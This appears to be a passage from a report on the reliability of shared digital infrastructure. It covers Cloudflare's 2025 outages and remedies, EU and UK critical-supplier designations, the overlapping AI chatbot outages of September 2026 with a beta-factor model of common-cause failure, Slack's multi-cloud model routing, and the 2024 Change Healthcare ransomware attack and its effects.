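| Change that reached every server | A feature file with duplicate entries | An instruction to turn off a test tool |
| New proxy | Crashed | Worked normally |
| Old proxy | Scored every visitor as a bot | Returned errors for sites with a common set of security rules |
| Time until most traffic recovered | About 3 hours | About 25 minutes |

The December outage followed largely the same pattern. A security change reached the whole network at once and triggered an old bug in code that did not handle bad or missing data. Google's June outage had also begun with a blank value and code that had never run before. The December outage was much shorter than November's because Cloudflare's staff quickly connected the errors with the change they had just made. Anthropic's website was again among those affected, and the company posted at 09:02 that Claude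 was unavailable and at 09:18 that an upstream provider had put a fix in place.

Running two versions of the proxy helped on 5 December, since customers already on the new one had no errors. But customers could not count on this, because those on the new version had fared worse less than three weeks earlier.

Cloudflare declared an emergency programme, and the affected teams put other work aside. Its *Code Orange* plan traced both outages to a difference between how the company released software and how it released configuration changes. Cloudflare released new software to its own employees first, then to growing shares of its customers, and automatically reversed a release if errors rose. Configuration changes skipped these steps. The company had valued the speed because a new defence could reach every customer before attackers did, but it concluded that changes rarely needed to be that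 fast.

In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that the programme was complete. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages. If a machine receives a file it cannot read, it keeps the last good one, which Cloudflare calls failing "stale". If there is no earlier file, the software fails open or closed, depending on what engineers chose for that product. Bot detection fails open. Cloudflare also set up backup sign-in routes to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April. It says the November file would now be stopped after affecting a small percentage of traffic.

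Keeping the old configuration file would have prevented the November crash even if the bad one had been distributed everywhere. If bot detection fails open, a chat website still needs its own usage limits to restrict automated scripts.

### Europe's list of critical suppliers

On the day of the November outage, the EU's financial supervisors published their first list of technology suppliers critical to finance, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Regulators were worried about how an outage at a supplier used by many banks would affect the financial sector, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

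The *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, names 19 companies but not Cloudflare. The 19 include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, several telecoms companies and the data-centre company Equinix.

The list gives no reasons for leaving a company out. The law covers network infrastructure as well as cloud computing and software, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains, so Cloudflare's type of business does not exclude it. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the supervisors began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, then weighed factors such as a supplier's importance to the financial system and how easily firms could replace it. Contracts may be a poor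 guide to the kind of dependence the November outage revealed. For example, a bank that uses a chatbot may have a contract with a software company that buys from a model company whose website sits behind Cloudflare.

One of the three EU supervisory authorities directly supervises each listed supplier as its lead overseer. It can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations, with fines in some circumstances, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Listed companies also face yearly risk analyses and must report to the overseer, as PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* describes. An unlisted company can ask to join the list. Banks remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, whether or not those suppliers are listed.

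An inspector who asked how Cloudflare released configuration changes might have found the gap before November 2025. But supervision does not guarantee this, and an overseer that can only recommend a change may wait a long time for it. Britain has a similar scheme with a shorter list, which had nine companies in November 2026, including subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Cloudflare is not on that list either.

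OpenAI and Anthropic are also not on the EU's list, which still had 19 names in early December 2026. Business Quarter reported that officials at a conference in Paris that month said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, and that one of them said AI companies had shown interest in joining. The officials gave no timetable. If the supervisors add the model companies, they could ask which outside networks the companies' services depend on, even if Cloudflare stays off the list.

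## Overlapping AI outages in September 2026 and Slack's use of two clouds

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (the chatbot of SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX) were failing at the same time for at least half an hour. An organisation using any of them as a backup for the others would have found all three failing. The Cloudflare outage of the previous November had also disrupted two rivals at once, but Cloudflare soon explained why. In September each company gave a different explanation, and none has confirmed a link.

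### What failed on 3 September

Anthropic began investigating errors at 13:26 UTC, according to company status notices reproduced in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Grok went down at 13:30, followed by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex at 14:43. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collects the companies' explanations. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026), a note from the research firm Info-Tech, compares the timelines.

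| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Fix in place at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |
| Gemini | about 14:45 | about 15:15 | None; Google posted no incident |

Claude's website, its API and the work tools Claude Code and Cowork all returned errors. Errors also affected Grok's website, its phone apps, its version inside the social network X and its API in two US regions. OpenAI's incident affected 15 parts of ChatGPT and four of Codex, though only some users lost access. The evidence on Gemini is weaker because it comes from user complaints and outside monitoring that Ars Technica reported and Tauschek relayed.

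How long all three were down depends on when OpenAI's outage ended. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, used the published timelines to calculate an overlap of 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's incident to the end of Claude's. But OpenAI had a fix in place after 34 minutes, and its status page later recorded another period of errors, so the true overlap was probably between 34 and 93 minutes.

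Claude's outage was also partial. Anthropic's list of models with errors, which it called exhaustive, included only the larger ones: several versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus. By 15:25 all but two versions of Opus had recovered. A gateway that could switch to a smaller Claude model would probably have kept working all morning without a second provider.

Customers learned of the overlap slowly. Duke University's IT office told its staff about the OpenAI outage without estimating when it would end. At 15:29 UTC, two hours after Anthropic's first notice, it added that Claude also had problems (Duke University, *AI*, 2026). Walker (2026) reported in *Widespread AI outage underway* that AI outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

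### Did the outages share a cause?

The best evidence for a link concerns Claude and Grok. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its unnamed "impacted compute partners" (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). Anthropic is one of SpaceX's largest customers for computing power. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's data centres in the Memphis area, according to the document SpaceX filed before selling shares (quoted in Willison, 2026). The capacity was due to come into use in May and June, so Claude was probably running there by September.

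The four-minute gap between the two failures fits this explanation. The failure of only some Claude models also fits, since a company may keep certain models on certain machines. Claude's earlier recovery is only weak evidence against it, because Anthropic could have moved the work to other data centres. However, Anthropic has never said that Memphis was the cause, and WIRED reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an external cause in its comments that day. An "infrastructure issue" could mean a problem at a rented data centre or a fault in Anthropic's own software.

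OpenAI's outage is harder to connect with the other two. It began 73 minutes after Grok's, and OpenAI blamed its own routing error. Tauschek found no broad outage at AWS, Microsoft Azure or Cloudflare that would explain the failures, and concluded that the evidence supported "overlapping outages, not one common outage".

If a problem in Memphis did bring down both Claude and Grok, customers had little chance of seeing the risk beforehand. Their makers sell competing models under separate contracts, and the connection between them appeared in a securities filing rather than in either product's documentation.

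### Overload when users switch to a rival

Outages can also overlap because one causes another. When a provider fails, people open a rival's website and gateways send requests to its API instead. The rival may not have enough spare chips to handle the extra traffic.

Suppose three providers each carry 100 units of traffic and could carry 120. If one fails and more than 40% of its users switch, divided evenly between the other two, each of those providers receives more than 20 extra units and starts to reject or delay requests. The problem is worse when the largest provider fails. If a service carrying 600 units goes down and only a tenth of its users move to a rival that carries 100, the rival's traffic rises by 60%.

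Retries then add to the load, because a program that gets an error commonly tries again, perhaps three times. If half of all attempts fail and programs retry immediately, every 100 original requests become about 188 attempts (100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5). The retries make more attempts fail, which leads to more retries. An overloaded provider may therefore stay down after the extra users have gone.

OpenAI described a surge of this kind inside its own service in *Increased errors for ChatGPT*. A database failure made ChatGPT return errors from 3:30 a.m. Pacific time. The cloud provider repaired the database 55 minutes later, but the errors continued until 7:08 because the web servers had become too busy to answer their health checks. The system treated them as broken and restarted them, which left even fewer servers for the remaining traffic. OpenAI believed that users retrying their requests had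 caused this second failure, and it ended the outage by changing the health check.

Automatic defences can have a similar effect. In July 2026 a network maintenance failure at an outside infrastructure provider cut off traffic to and from one region that OpenAI used. OpenAI (2026) reported that after service initially recovered, the provider's automated protection against attacks caused a second wave of disruption. Traffic from returning customers may have looked like an attack, though OpenAI's summary doesn't identify the trigger.

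It is unclear whether users switching between services contributed to the outages on 3 September. Claude and Grok had been down for over an hour when ChatGPT began to fail, so ChatGPT had probably gained users. Tauschek suggests traffic shifting and automated retries as one possible explanation. A routing error and an overload can also occur together. On 14 July, a mistaken routing change at OpenAI overloaded a small part of its capacity by sending it too much traffic, and ChatGPT's website failed for about 40 minutes.

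The reported trouble at Gemini is more suggestive. It began two minutes after ChatGPT's and ended two minutes before OpenAI's fix. By then, Gemini was the only one of the four big services that had not already failed. This is what one would expect if people were moving from ChatGPT to Gemini. But users also mistakenly report faults with a service to monitoring sites when a rival is down, and Google has confirmed nothing.

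In a similar case in June 2024, ChatGPT was down for nearly three hours, while Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had shorter problems the same morning, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Gemini seemed mostly normal, though some users briefly had trouble connecting. The shorter failures at the smaller services could have been caused by users moving over from ChatGPT, or they could have been a coincidence.

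Failover makes this risk larger as more organisations adopt it. One company switching to a rival in an emergency makes no difference to the rival's load, but if thousands of gateways list the same backup first, their requests all arrive within seconds, much faster than if people switched by hand. A backup that worked in a test may therefore be unavailable in a real outage. Organisations can protect themselves by paying a provider to reserve capacity for them, or by running a small, openly published model on their own machines, which other customers don't share.

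### The beta-factor model

The availability formula for a gateway assumes that providers fail independently. The beta-factor model, which reliability engineers developed in the 1970s for the safety systems of nuclear reactors, is a simple way to relax that assumption. It divides each component's downtime into a share β, from causes that stop all the components at once, and a share 1 − β, from causes particular to that component.

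Let u be the share of time for which each of n providers is down. The share of time for which all of them are down together is approximately

U = βu + [(1 − β)u]ⁿ

The first term is the chance of an outage from a common cause, and the second is the chance that separate faults coincide. Three providers that are each available 99.5% of the time have u = 0.005. If they share no common cause (β = 0), U is 0.005 cubed, so all three are down together for about 4 seconds a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a common cause (β = 0.1), the first term is 0.0005, or 4.4 hours a year, and the second adds only 3 seconds.

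| β | Two providers down together, per year | Three providers down together, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 0.01 | 39 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 0.05 | 2.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 0.1 | 4.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 0.3 | 13.2 hours | 13.1 hours |

For a customer with two providers and β at 0.1, adding a third would cut downtime by about ten minutes a year, while halving β would cut it by more than two hours. So an organisation with two providers should usually make them more different, for instance by choosing a backup on another cloud and another network, rather than add more of them.

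Even a modest backup can greatly reduce the time a customer has no working model, provided it fails independently. If the customer adds a model on its own machines that works only 99% of the time but shares no cause of failure with the three providers, all four would be down together for about 1% of the 4.4 hours a year when all three providers are down, or less than three minutes.

Common causes of failure also slightly raise the availability a gateway needs to match a direct connection to one provider. It needs 99.50001% if the providers fail independently and 99.55% with β at 0.1. A 99.9% gateway in front of the three providers would still cut the customer's downtime from about 44 hours a year to 13, compared with 9 if the providers failed independently.

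In the model, a common cause stops every provider, but a real one might stop only two out of three, as the Memphis outage may have done. Engineers have versions with more parameters for such cases. The model also uses a fixed β that depends only on the equipment. When a provider fails, the overflow to its rivals depends on how many users and gateways switch, so β may rise as failover becomes more common, even if no provider changes anything.

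### Estimating β for AI providers

The value of 0.1 is only an example. Estimating the actual value would require the start, end and cause of every outage at each provider over several years, with times measured the same way for all of them. Ticong's calculation covers one morning and three companies.

Status pages are a poor source for outage times. Companies decide when an incident begins and how serious it must be to count, and the pages average over many customers. OpenAI's status page has listed uptime of 99.26% for ChatGPT, which would mean about 65 hours of downtime a year, and 99.97% for its APIs, which would mean under three hours. OpenAI warns that availability may vary with a customer's subscription, model and features. ChatGPT's figure is lower than that of any of its 16 parts, so it probably counts the time when any part was failing. For someone who only wanted to hold a conversation,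 uptime was 99.95%.

Independent probes would be more reliable. A monitoring company could send the same short request to every provider's models in each region once a minute and record errors and delays. It could then count the minutes in which several providers failed together. Tauschek recommends that customers run such tests on the exact models they use instead of waiting for the provider to report a problem.

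The cause of overlapping outages is harder to obtain, because only the companies know it. Without it, an analyst cannot tell whether the outages came from a shared supplier, from users overflowing from one service to another, or from chance, and each calls for a different remedy. Overlap alone can also mislead, because outages tend to cluster on weekday mornings in the United States, when providers are busiest and their engineers are making changes.

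This clustering makes the overlap on 3 September less surprising. If three independent providers were each down 0.5% of the time, with outages spread evenly over the year, they would take about 500 years to accumulate 34 minutes of joint downtime. If each were instead down as often as OpenAI's page suggests for ChatGPT, and all the downtime fell in the busiest quarter of the week, joint downtime would be more than three minutes a year, and 34 minutes would take about ten years. On those assumptions a coincidence is unlikely but not absurd, especially since people look for a pattern only after something unusual happens.

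Even good data would leave β uncertain for a long time, because common causes are rare. If each provider has 20 outages a year and one of them affects all the providers, the natural estimate of β is 1 in 20, or 0.05. But with a single event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.28. For three providers with 99.5% availability, that means between about 3 minutes and 12 hours of shared downtime a year.

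A customer also needs the value of β for the way it reaches the models. Cloudflare's November 2025 outage disrupted the ChatGPT and Claude websites for about three hours. If each website was down for 44 hours that year, this outage alone would make β between them about 0.07. It would add almost nothing to β between the two companies' APIs, which were largely unaffected.

### Slack's move from one AWS service to two clouds

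The workplace messaging company Slack uses language models to summarise channels, answer searches and write regular digests called Recaps. *Slack AI: The Path to Multi-Cloud*, a history of the system that Slack's engineers published in 2026, describes four phases over three years. Most of them began with a problem that the previous phase had created.

In early 2023 Slack started on Amazon SageMaker, an AWS service in which the customer manages the machines that run a model. AWS kept the models in an isolated network, where the model company could not see Slack's data and Slack could not see the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Slack ran copies in several AWS regions, but it had to plan capacity and balance traffic itself. New copies were slow to start, the Nvidia chips they needed were often unavailable, and Slack paid for idle machines to be ready for peak hours. New versions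 of Anthropic's models also reached Amazon Bedrock weeks or months before SageMaker.

In mid-2024 Slack moved to Bedrock, where AWS runs the machines, and bought reserved capacity in units that each process a set number of tokens per minute. Before switching, its engineers sent copies of real requests to Bedrock to find out how many units would match the old system, and compared the two systems' answers. They then moved traffic over gradually, with controls that could reverse the move in seconds. Slack reports that customers experienced no incidents. But the reserved capacity had to cover the American morning rush, so much of it was idle at night and at weekends. Contracts ran for one to six months, and Slack often put off switching to a better model until a contract expired.

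In the third phase, Slack moved partly to on-demand capacity, which it pays for only when it uses it. It kept reserved capacity for busy features where people wait for the answer, and sent the overflow from sudden surges to on-demand capacity. Nightly Recaps moved to on-demand capacity entirely. Slack could now give a feature a new model within a day. But AWS shares this capacity among all its customers, so one fault in the shared pool could affect every AI feature in Slack at once. The engineers called this a "concentration risk" and responded by giving each feature a ranked list of models. The system moved down the list when the first choice became slow or returned errors.

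By early 2026 Slack had added Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It gives four reasons:

- Switching among models inside AWS could not protect Slack from an outage of AWS itself.
- Different models suited different features.
- Some of the best models were available on only one cloud.
- A second cloud let Slack choose the fastest working endpoint (the address where a model answers requests) at any given moment.

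The AWS outage of October 2025 had disrupted Slack a few months earlier, according to Tauschek, although Slack's history does not mention it.

Slack reports that its quality measures for complex reasoning tasks improved by about 10% and that response time for short, frequent requests fell by about 67%. Both gains come from matching models to features. They are evidence for having a wide choice of models, which a single large catalogue might also have provided. Slack publishes no reliability figures from before and after the change, so the case for the second cloud as a backup is based on reasoning rather than results.

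Using two clouds created extra work, mostly for Slack's engineers. The clouds use different request formats, error codes and usage limits, so Slack built a layer that translates them into one form. It also had to build its own monitoring, because neither cloud's dashboard covers the other. Working out what each feature costs became harder once requests could move between two billing systems. The engineers on call now have to understand both clouds, and Slack's legal, security and compliance teams had to approve the second one before any customer data went there.

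Slack buys models from cloud catalogues, which may affect whether an outage like Claude's reaches it. Anthropic's notices on 3 September covered its own website, API and work tools. Customers who reached Claude through Bedrock were using AWS's service and may have avoided the errors, although AWS has published nothing about whether they did.

### How Slack's circuit breaker reopens

A circuit breaker temporarily stops calls to a failing service, as LiteLLM's does when its cache stops responding. Slack's routing layer has one for each endpoint, which monitors the time until the first token of an answer arrives, the rate of server errors, and the time within which 90% of requests finish. Slack also treats throttling errors and falling customer ratings as signs that a model has deteriorated.

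Measuring speed matters because a failing model often still answers requests. Slack's circuit breaker treats a slow model as a broken one, so it would probably catch a fault like the one Nguyen's health check missed.

When a measure crosses its limit, the breaker trips and the layer sends the feature's requests to the next suitable model. Slack's breaker then tests the troubled endpoint with a small number of requests. If they succeed, it raises the endpoint's share step by step until all the traffic is back. If they fail, most users don't notice, because their requests are still going elsewhere. A simple breaker would instead wait a fixed time and then restore all the traffic at once.

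Gradual reopening protects the provider as well as Slack. Suppose a provider has just restarted with a third of its normal capacity. If every customer's gateway restores all its traffic at once, the provider gets three times what it can handle and fails again. If every gateway starts at 5%, the provider has spare capacity while it brings back the rest of its machines. But this works only if most customers do it, and a customer that restores all its traffic at once recovers sooner when the provider is healthy.

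A circuit breaker can respond wrongly when an error code is misleading. An HTTP 429 response normally means that the customer has sent too many requests, so a program may wait instead of switching to another provider. In June 2026, a fault at OpenAI caused it to wrongly reject Codex requests with this code for a little over two hours (OpenAI, 2026). A gateway that only waited would have stayed with the faulty service. Slack's layer handles the equivalent messages from both clouds in the same way and can respond by switching to another model.

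A breaker can also make a general overload worse. If two endpoints of equal capacity are each running at 80% and the first slows down, the breaker moves all its traffic to the second, which then has 160% of the load it can handle. The second endpoint's breaker trips too, and the traffic goes back to the first. The system therefore needs a rule for which requests to drop or delay. Slack's nightly Recaps could wait an hour, for example, while a person who has asked for a summary is waiting for it on screen. Slack does not say what the layer does when every model on a feature's list has tripped.

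Agents make switching to a backup model even harder, because a failed request may be one step in a long task. Tauschek recommends saving progress at checkpoints and designing each action so that repeating it has no further effect. Otherwise the backup model might send an email or issue a refund a second time.

### The routing layer as the new shared component

Slack writes that the new architecture has "removed single points of failure". This is plausible for the cloud suppliers, since either could fail without stopping every feature, but every request still passes through the routing layer. If each cloud is available 99.5% of the time and a tenth of its downtime comes from causes that affect both clouds (β = 0.1), they are down together for about 4.6 hours a year. A routing layer with 99.9% availability would be down for almost nine hours, roughly two thirds of the total downtime.

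The layer could also do damage while it is running. If an engineer set the limit for slow answers too low, the breaker would trip on healthy endpoints and push their traffic onto the backups. OpenAI's existing safeguards did not stop the mistaken routing change of 14 July. One defence is a fixed ceiling on the traffic the layer may send to each endpoint, which changes to the routing rules cannot override.

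Slack says very little about protecting the layer itself. It does not say how many copies it runs, how it releases changes to the ranked lists and limits, or what happens to a feature if the layer fails. Some practices it describes elsewhere would help. Its engineers test a new model on a percentage of traffic first, and during the move to Bedrock they could reverse a change in seconds. Testing changes to the limits on part of the traffic first would have caught the kind of error that Cloudflare sent to its whole network at once.

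If the layer runs only on AWS, an AWS outage would also cut Slack off from Google's models just when it needed them. Slack's sign-in to Google could have the same weakness. Slack uses "secretless" authentication, in which programs prove their identity with short-lived credentials instead of a stored API key, so there is no permanent key to steal. But if AWS issues those credentials, a failure of its identity service could lock Slack out of both clouds. The October 2025 outage disrupted AWS identity services.

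If features can call a model directly when the routing layer stops responding, those calls need their own limits, because thousands of them could go to the same model at once. Tauschek advises companies to practise by disabling a provider, a region or a sign-in service, and to measure how long the switch takes and how good the backup's answers are. These tests should also include disabling the routing layer.

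## The Change Healthcare ransomware attack, 2024

On 21 February 2024, criminals encrypted the computer systems of Change Healthcare, which carries insurance claims between American medical providers and insurers. Change's owner, UnitedHealth Group, shut the platform down on purpose and needed weeks to restore its main services because it could no longer trust the machines. The outages at Google, AWS and Cloudflare, by contrast, began with mistakes, and engineers ended them within a day. Change did not sell access to AI models, but researchers have measured the harm from its failure in far more detail than that from any of the AI outages.

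### What a claims clearinghouse does

In the United States, insurers pay most medical bills, and one hospital may deal with dozens of insurers. A claims clearinghouse is a shared intermediary that connects them. Before treating a patient, a hospital asks the clearinghouse whether the patient's insurance covers the treatment. The Office of Financial Research (2024), part of the US Treasury, compares this to a card processor checking a customer's balance before approving a purchase. After treatment, the hospital sends the clearinghouse a claim. The clearinghouse checks it for errors, passes it to the right insurer and may also carry the payment back.

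Pharmacies use a faster version called a switch. *Monitoring the Cyberattack* (2024), from IQVIA, a company that sells prescription data, describes how it works. While the patient waits at the counter, the pharmacist enters the prescription, the switch sends the claim to the insurer, and the insurer either rejects it or approves it and sets the patient's share. Discount cards that help patients pay their share use the same network.

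A clearinghouse saves a lot of work. If 1,000 medical providers each connected directly to 50 insurers, they would need 50,000 connections. Through one clearinghouse, they need 1,050. Each new member makes the clearinghouse more useful to the others, so the business tends to concentrate in a few large companies.

Change Healthcare was the largest medical claims clearinghouse in the United States. About 189,000 medical providers used it, and it handled some $2 trillion in claims a year. The Office of Financial Research put that at 44% of the money flowing through American medicine in 2024. According to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (2024), it processed 15 billion transactions a year and touched one in three patient records.

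Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told senators that Change processed about 6% of all payments, a much smaller figure. The two figures measure different things, since Change carried many claims that insurers paid by other routes. The larger figure is a better guide to the risk because insurers can't pay claims they don't receive.

### Nine days inside the network

*Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), given to the Senate Finance Committee on 1 May, is the fullest account of the attack. On 12 February, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a Citrix portal that let staff use company desktops remotely. The portal lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password.

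Roll Call (2024) reported that UnitedHealth already required this protection across the whole company, and that Change's experts had published articles in 2022 urging better security in health care. Nebraska's attorney general, who later sued, alleges that the username and password belonged to a low-level customer support employee and had appeared in a chat group for stolen credentials (The HIPAA Journal, *Nebraska AG's Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss*).

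The intruders moved from system to system and copied data. Nine days after entering, they launched ransomware, which encrypts files so the owner can't use them without a key. Nebraska alleges that the intruders had created administrator accounts and that Change noticed nothing until its files were locked. Claims were processed normally during those nine days, so a monitor that measured only speed and errors would not have detected the intrusion.

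A Russia-linked group called BlackCat, or ALPHV, claimed responsibility. The Congressional Research Service's *The Change Healthcare Cyberattack and Response Considerations for Policymakers* (2024) reports that the FBI had seized the group's websites two months earlier, and that the group then threatened to retaliate against American health care providers.

UnitedHealth didn't know how the attackers had got in, so it immediately cut Change's data centres off from everything else. The ransomware apparently never reached UnitedHealth's other businesses or its customers, and Witty told senators that the disconnection "contained the blast radius to just Change" (Report on Patient Privacy (2024)). But the shutdown itself disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the country. According to *Background on Change Healthcare Cyber Attack*, by the billing trade association HBMA, disconnecting Change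 probably stopped the attack from spreading but left medical practices unable to send claims to most insurers or receive payments from them.

According to Southwick (2024), Witty ordered the payment of a $22 million ransom to protect patients' data, but the payment did not protect it. The group kept the money and shut down without paying the partner who had carried out the attack. The partner still had a copy of the data and took it to another group, RansomHub, which demanded more money. UnitedHealth did not pay again.

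### Restoring a platform that nobody could trust

Google's engineers ended their June 2025 outage by turning off one faulty check, but Change's engineers could not recover that way because the attackers might have left a way back in on any machine. With help from outside security companies, they replaced thousands of laptops, changed credentials, and rebuilt the data centre network and core services. Change had backups, but according to the Office of Financial Research it had not isolated them properly, and the attack reached them too.

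UnitedHealth restored pharmacy services first. By 7 March, two weeks after the attack, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again. Hospitals and doctors began to reconnect in stages from the week of 18 March. By 1 May, Change was processing payments at about 86% of its level before the attack, and at the end of August it was still trying to restore some services. By comparison, central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, aim to recover from a failure within two hours.

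Some practices still had trouble submitting claims after Change restored its service. Witty testified that medical claims were flowing at near normal levels, but a week earlier three quarters of the doctors and staff in an informal survey had reported barriers to submitting claims. One said that insurers were asking for electronic claims because Change was back, but the software their practice used to reach it would not be ready for months. Many practices connected to Change through another company's product, so they needed that product to be working again too.

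### The harm in money

Most of the well-known figures come from three surveys conducted during the crisis. The American Hospital Association sent its questionnaire to every US hospital. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, invited replies to its survey, *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024), through state and specialist medical societies. It published a follow-up under the same title nearly five weeks after the first survey opened.

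| Survey | Dates in 2024 | Replies | Money | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 9–12 March | Nearly 1,000 | 94% reported a financial effect | 74% reported a direct effect on patient care |
| Doctors, first survey | 26 March–3 April | Over 1,400 | 55% had used personal funds for expenses | 15% had cut office hours |
| Doctors, second survey | 19–24 April | 593 | 62% were still using personal funds | 15% had cut office hours |

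These surveys reached people quickly, but their percentages do not describe all hospitals or doctors. The hospital replies would be under a quarter of the 4,400 hospitals that researchers later studied, and a hospital in trouble had more reason to answer. Most of the doctors' replies came from practices with ten or fewer doctors, which tend to have little cash. Respondents could also skip questions, and only 786 people answered the one on personal funds in the first survey. The 55% who said yes were therefore about 430 people, or 31% of everyone who took part, but the Office of Financial Research reported the result as 55% of doctors. The rise to 62% in the second survey is not evidence that things got worse, because different people answered.

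The surveys also relied on respondents' own judgment of the effect, with no normal month for comparison, and took place while both associations were pressing the government for help. The results could not be used to distinguish late payments from lost ones.

In a peer-reviewed study published in *Health Affairs* in December 2025, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues compared Medicare payments to nearly 4,400 hospitals during the first six weeks of the outage with payments in the same weeks of 2023. (Medicare is the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65.) McDill (2025) described the study for the university in *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program*. The researchers obtained the records of an emergency programme that advanced money to providers, which 11% of the hospitals had used. Medicare revenue at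 these hospitals fell by 66%. It hardly changed at the median hospital that did not use the programme, according to Healthcare Dive (2025). But 312 hospitals outside the programme lost at least as much as the typical hospital inside it, and these were more often small and rural.

If 66% was the median loss, as Healthcare Dive reported, about half of the 476 hospitals in the programme lost that much or more. Adding the 312 others gives roughly 550 hospitals, or one in eight of those studied, that lost about two thirds or more of their Medicare income for six weeks. That share is far below the survey's 94%, but both figures may be right. A hospital could lose private insurers' payments while Medicare kept paying, and "financial effect" in the survey could include overtime for staff who sent claims by hand.

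Revenue at the hospitals in the programme rose above 2023 levels in April and May (Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*), so much of the money was only delayed. For a small practice, a delay can be as dangerous as a loss. A practice that normally spends everything it earns, has four weeks of costs in the bank and loses 70% of its income would run out of cash in just under six weeks (4 ÷ 0.7), which in this case was the beginning of April. A large hospital with four months of costs in reserve would last almost six months with the same percentage loss. In the second doctors' survey, 26% of respondents said their revenue in the past week was down by more than 70%.

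The emergency money was poorly matched to these differences. UnitedHealth had advanced $6.5 billion by late April, and Medicare eventually advanced $3.3 billion. The Office of Financial Research calculated that the two sums together equalled about 2.6% of the claims Change normally handles in a quarter, and judged the help probably inadequate, especially for small providers. But most hospitals in the Medicare programme received more than they had lost, because each could claim 30 days of its usual Medicare income, whatever its losses. The median surplus was $314,302, and about a third of the hospitals received less than they had lost.

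UnitedHealth's own response cost $2.4 billion, according to Jiang, Ross and Bai (2025), in *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems*.

### The harm to patients and their privacy

The effect on patients' health is much less certain, and Neprash's team left it to future research. IQVIA tracked prescriptions to 15 March and found that the number filled nationally followed its usual pattern. The share that patients paid for in cash rose only from 3.3% to 3.8% and then fell back. The disruption to prescriptions was limited partly because other switches took over much of the traffic and about 90% of pharmacies had some electronic workaround.

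The number of medical claims in IQVIA's data fell by almost a quarter in the week of the attack, but the company attributed this mostly to missing data. Claims for heart attacks also fell sharply, though people with heart attacks were presumably still going to hospital. IQVIA sells this data, so it had an interest in showing that its figures were still sound, but its explanation is reasonable.

However, national totals can hide serious harm to a few people. The totals ordinarily move by a few per cent from week to week, and 1% of tens of millions of weekly prescriptions is hundreds of thousands. The people most at risk were those who needed discount cards to afford expensive drugs. In the National Community Pharmacists Association's *The Impact of CHC Cyberattack on North Carolina Patients and Community Pharmacy* (2024), pharmacists reported that some patients went without medicine and others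 paid much more than usual. One doctor told the American Medical Association about a patient who could not get a biological drug for two months and whose disease flared up badly, but nobody has counted such cases.

In July 2024, Change told the government that the data breach affected 500 people, a placeholder figure. It raised the number to 100 million, then 190 million, and finally to 192.7 million in July 2025, more than half the US population. This is the largest health data breach ever reported on the government's breach portal, which now shows the final figure. That figure may be slightly too high because Change could not remove every duplicate. The stolen data included names, Social Security numbers, diagnoses and billing details. Witty said in May 2024 that investigators had not found doctors' charts or full medical histories in it.

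Change often could not tell people which hospital or insurer their data had come from, because a clearinghouse doesn't always receive that name. In New Hampshire, it sent letters that did not name the source to 188,183 of the 655,282 people affected. If the proportion was the same everywhere, about 55 million people learned that someone had stolen their records from a company they had probably never heard of, but not how that company had got them.

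### Why customers could not simply switch

Two thirds of the hospitals in the March survey said it was difficult or very difficult to change clearinghouses. To change, a medical practice had to deal with its software supplier, its insurers and the new clearinghouse, and any of them could delay the switch.

Doctors usually send claims from the program that holds their patients' records, and that program has to support the new clearinghouse. In the second survey of doctors, 32% said their program did not support it. One was waiting for the supplier to rewrite its software and said the supplier was in no hurry.

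The practice then has to enrol with each insurer again so that claims and payment details can pass through the new clearinghouse. A practice that bills 20 insurers must complete 20 enrolments, and it can't send electronic claims to an insurer until that insurer's enrolment is done. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) offered in March to help providers in its own programmes switch, but it could not handle enrolment with private insurers. Time was the most common obstacle, cited by 54% of respondents who had not switched. One practice received 9,000 denials after it switched, and another paid about $10,000 just to set up a backup.

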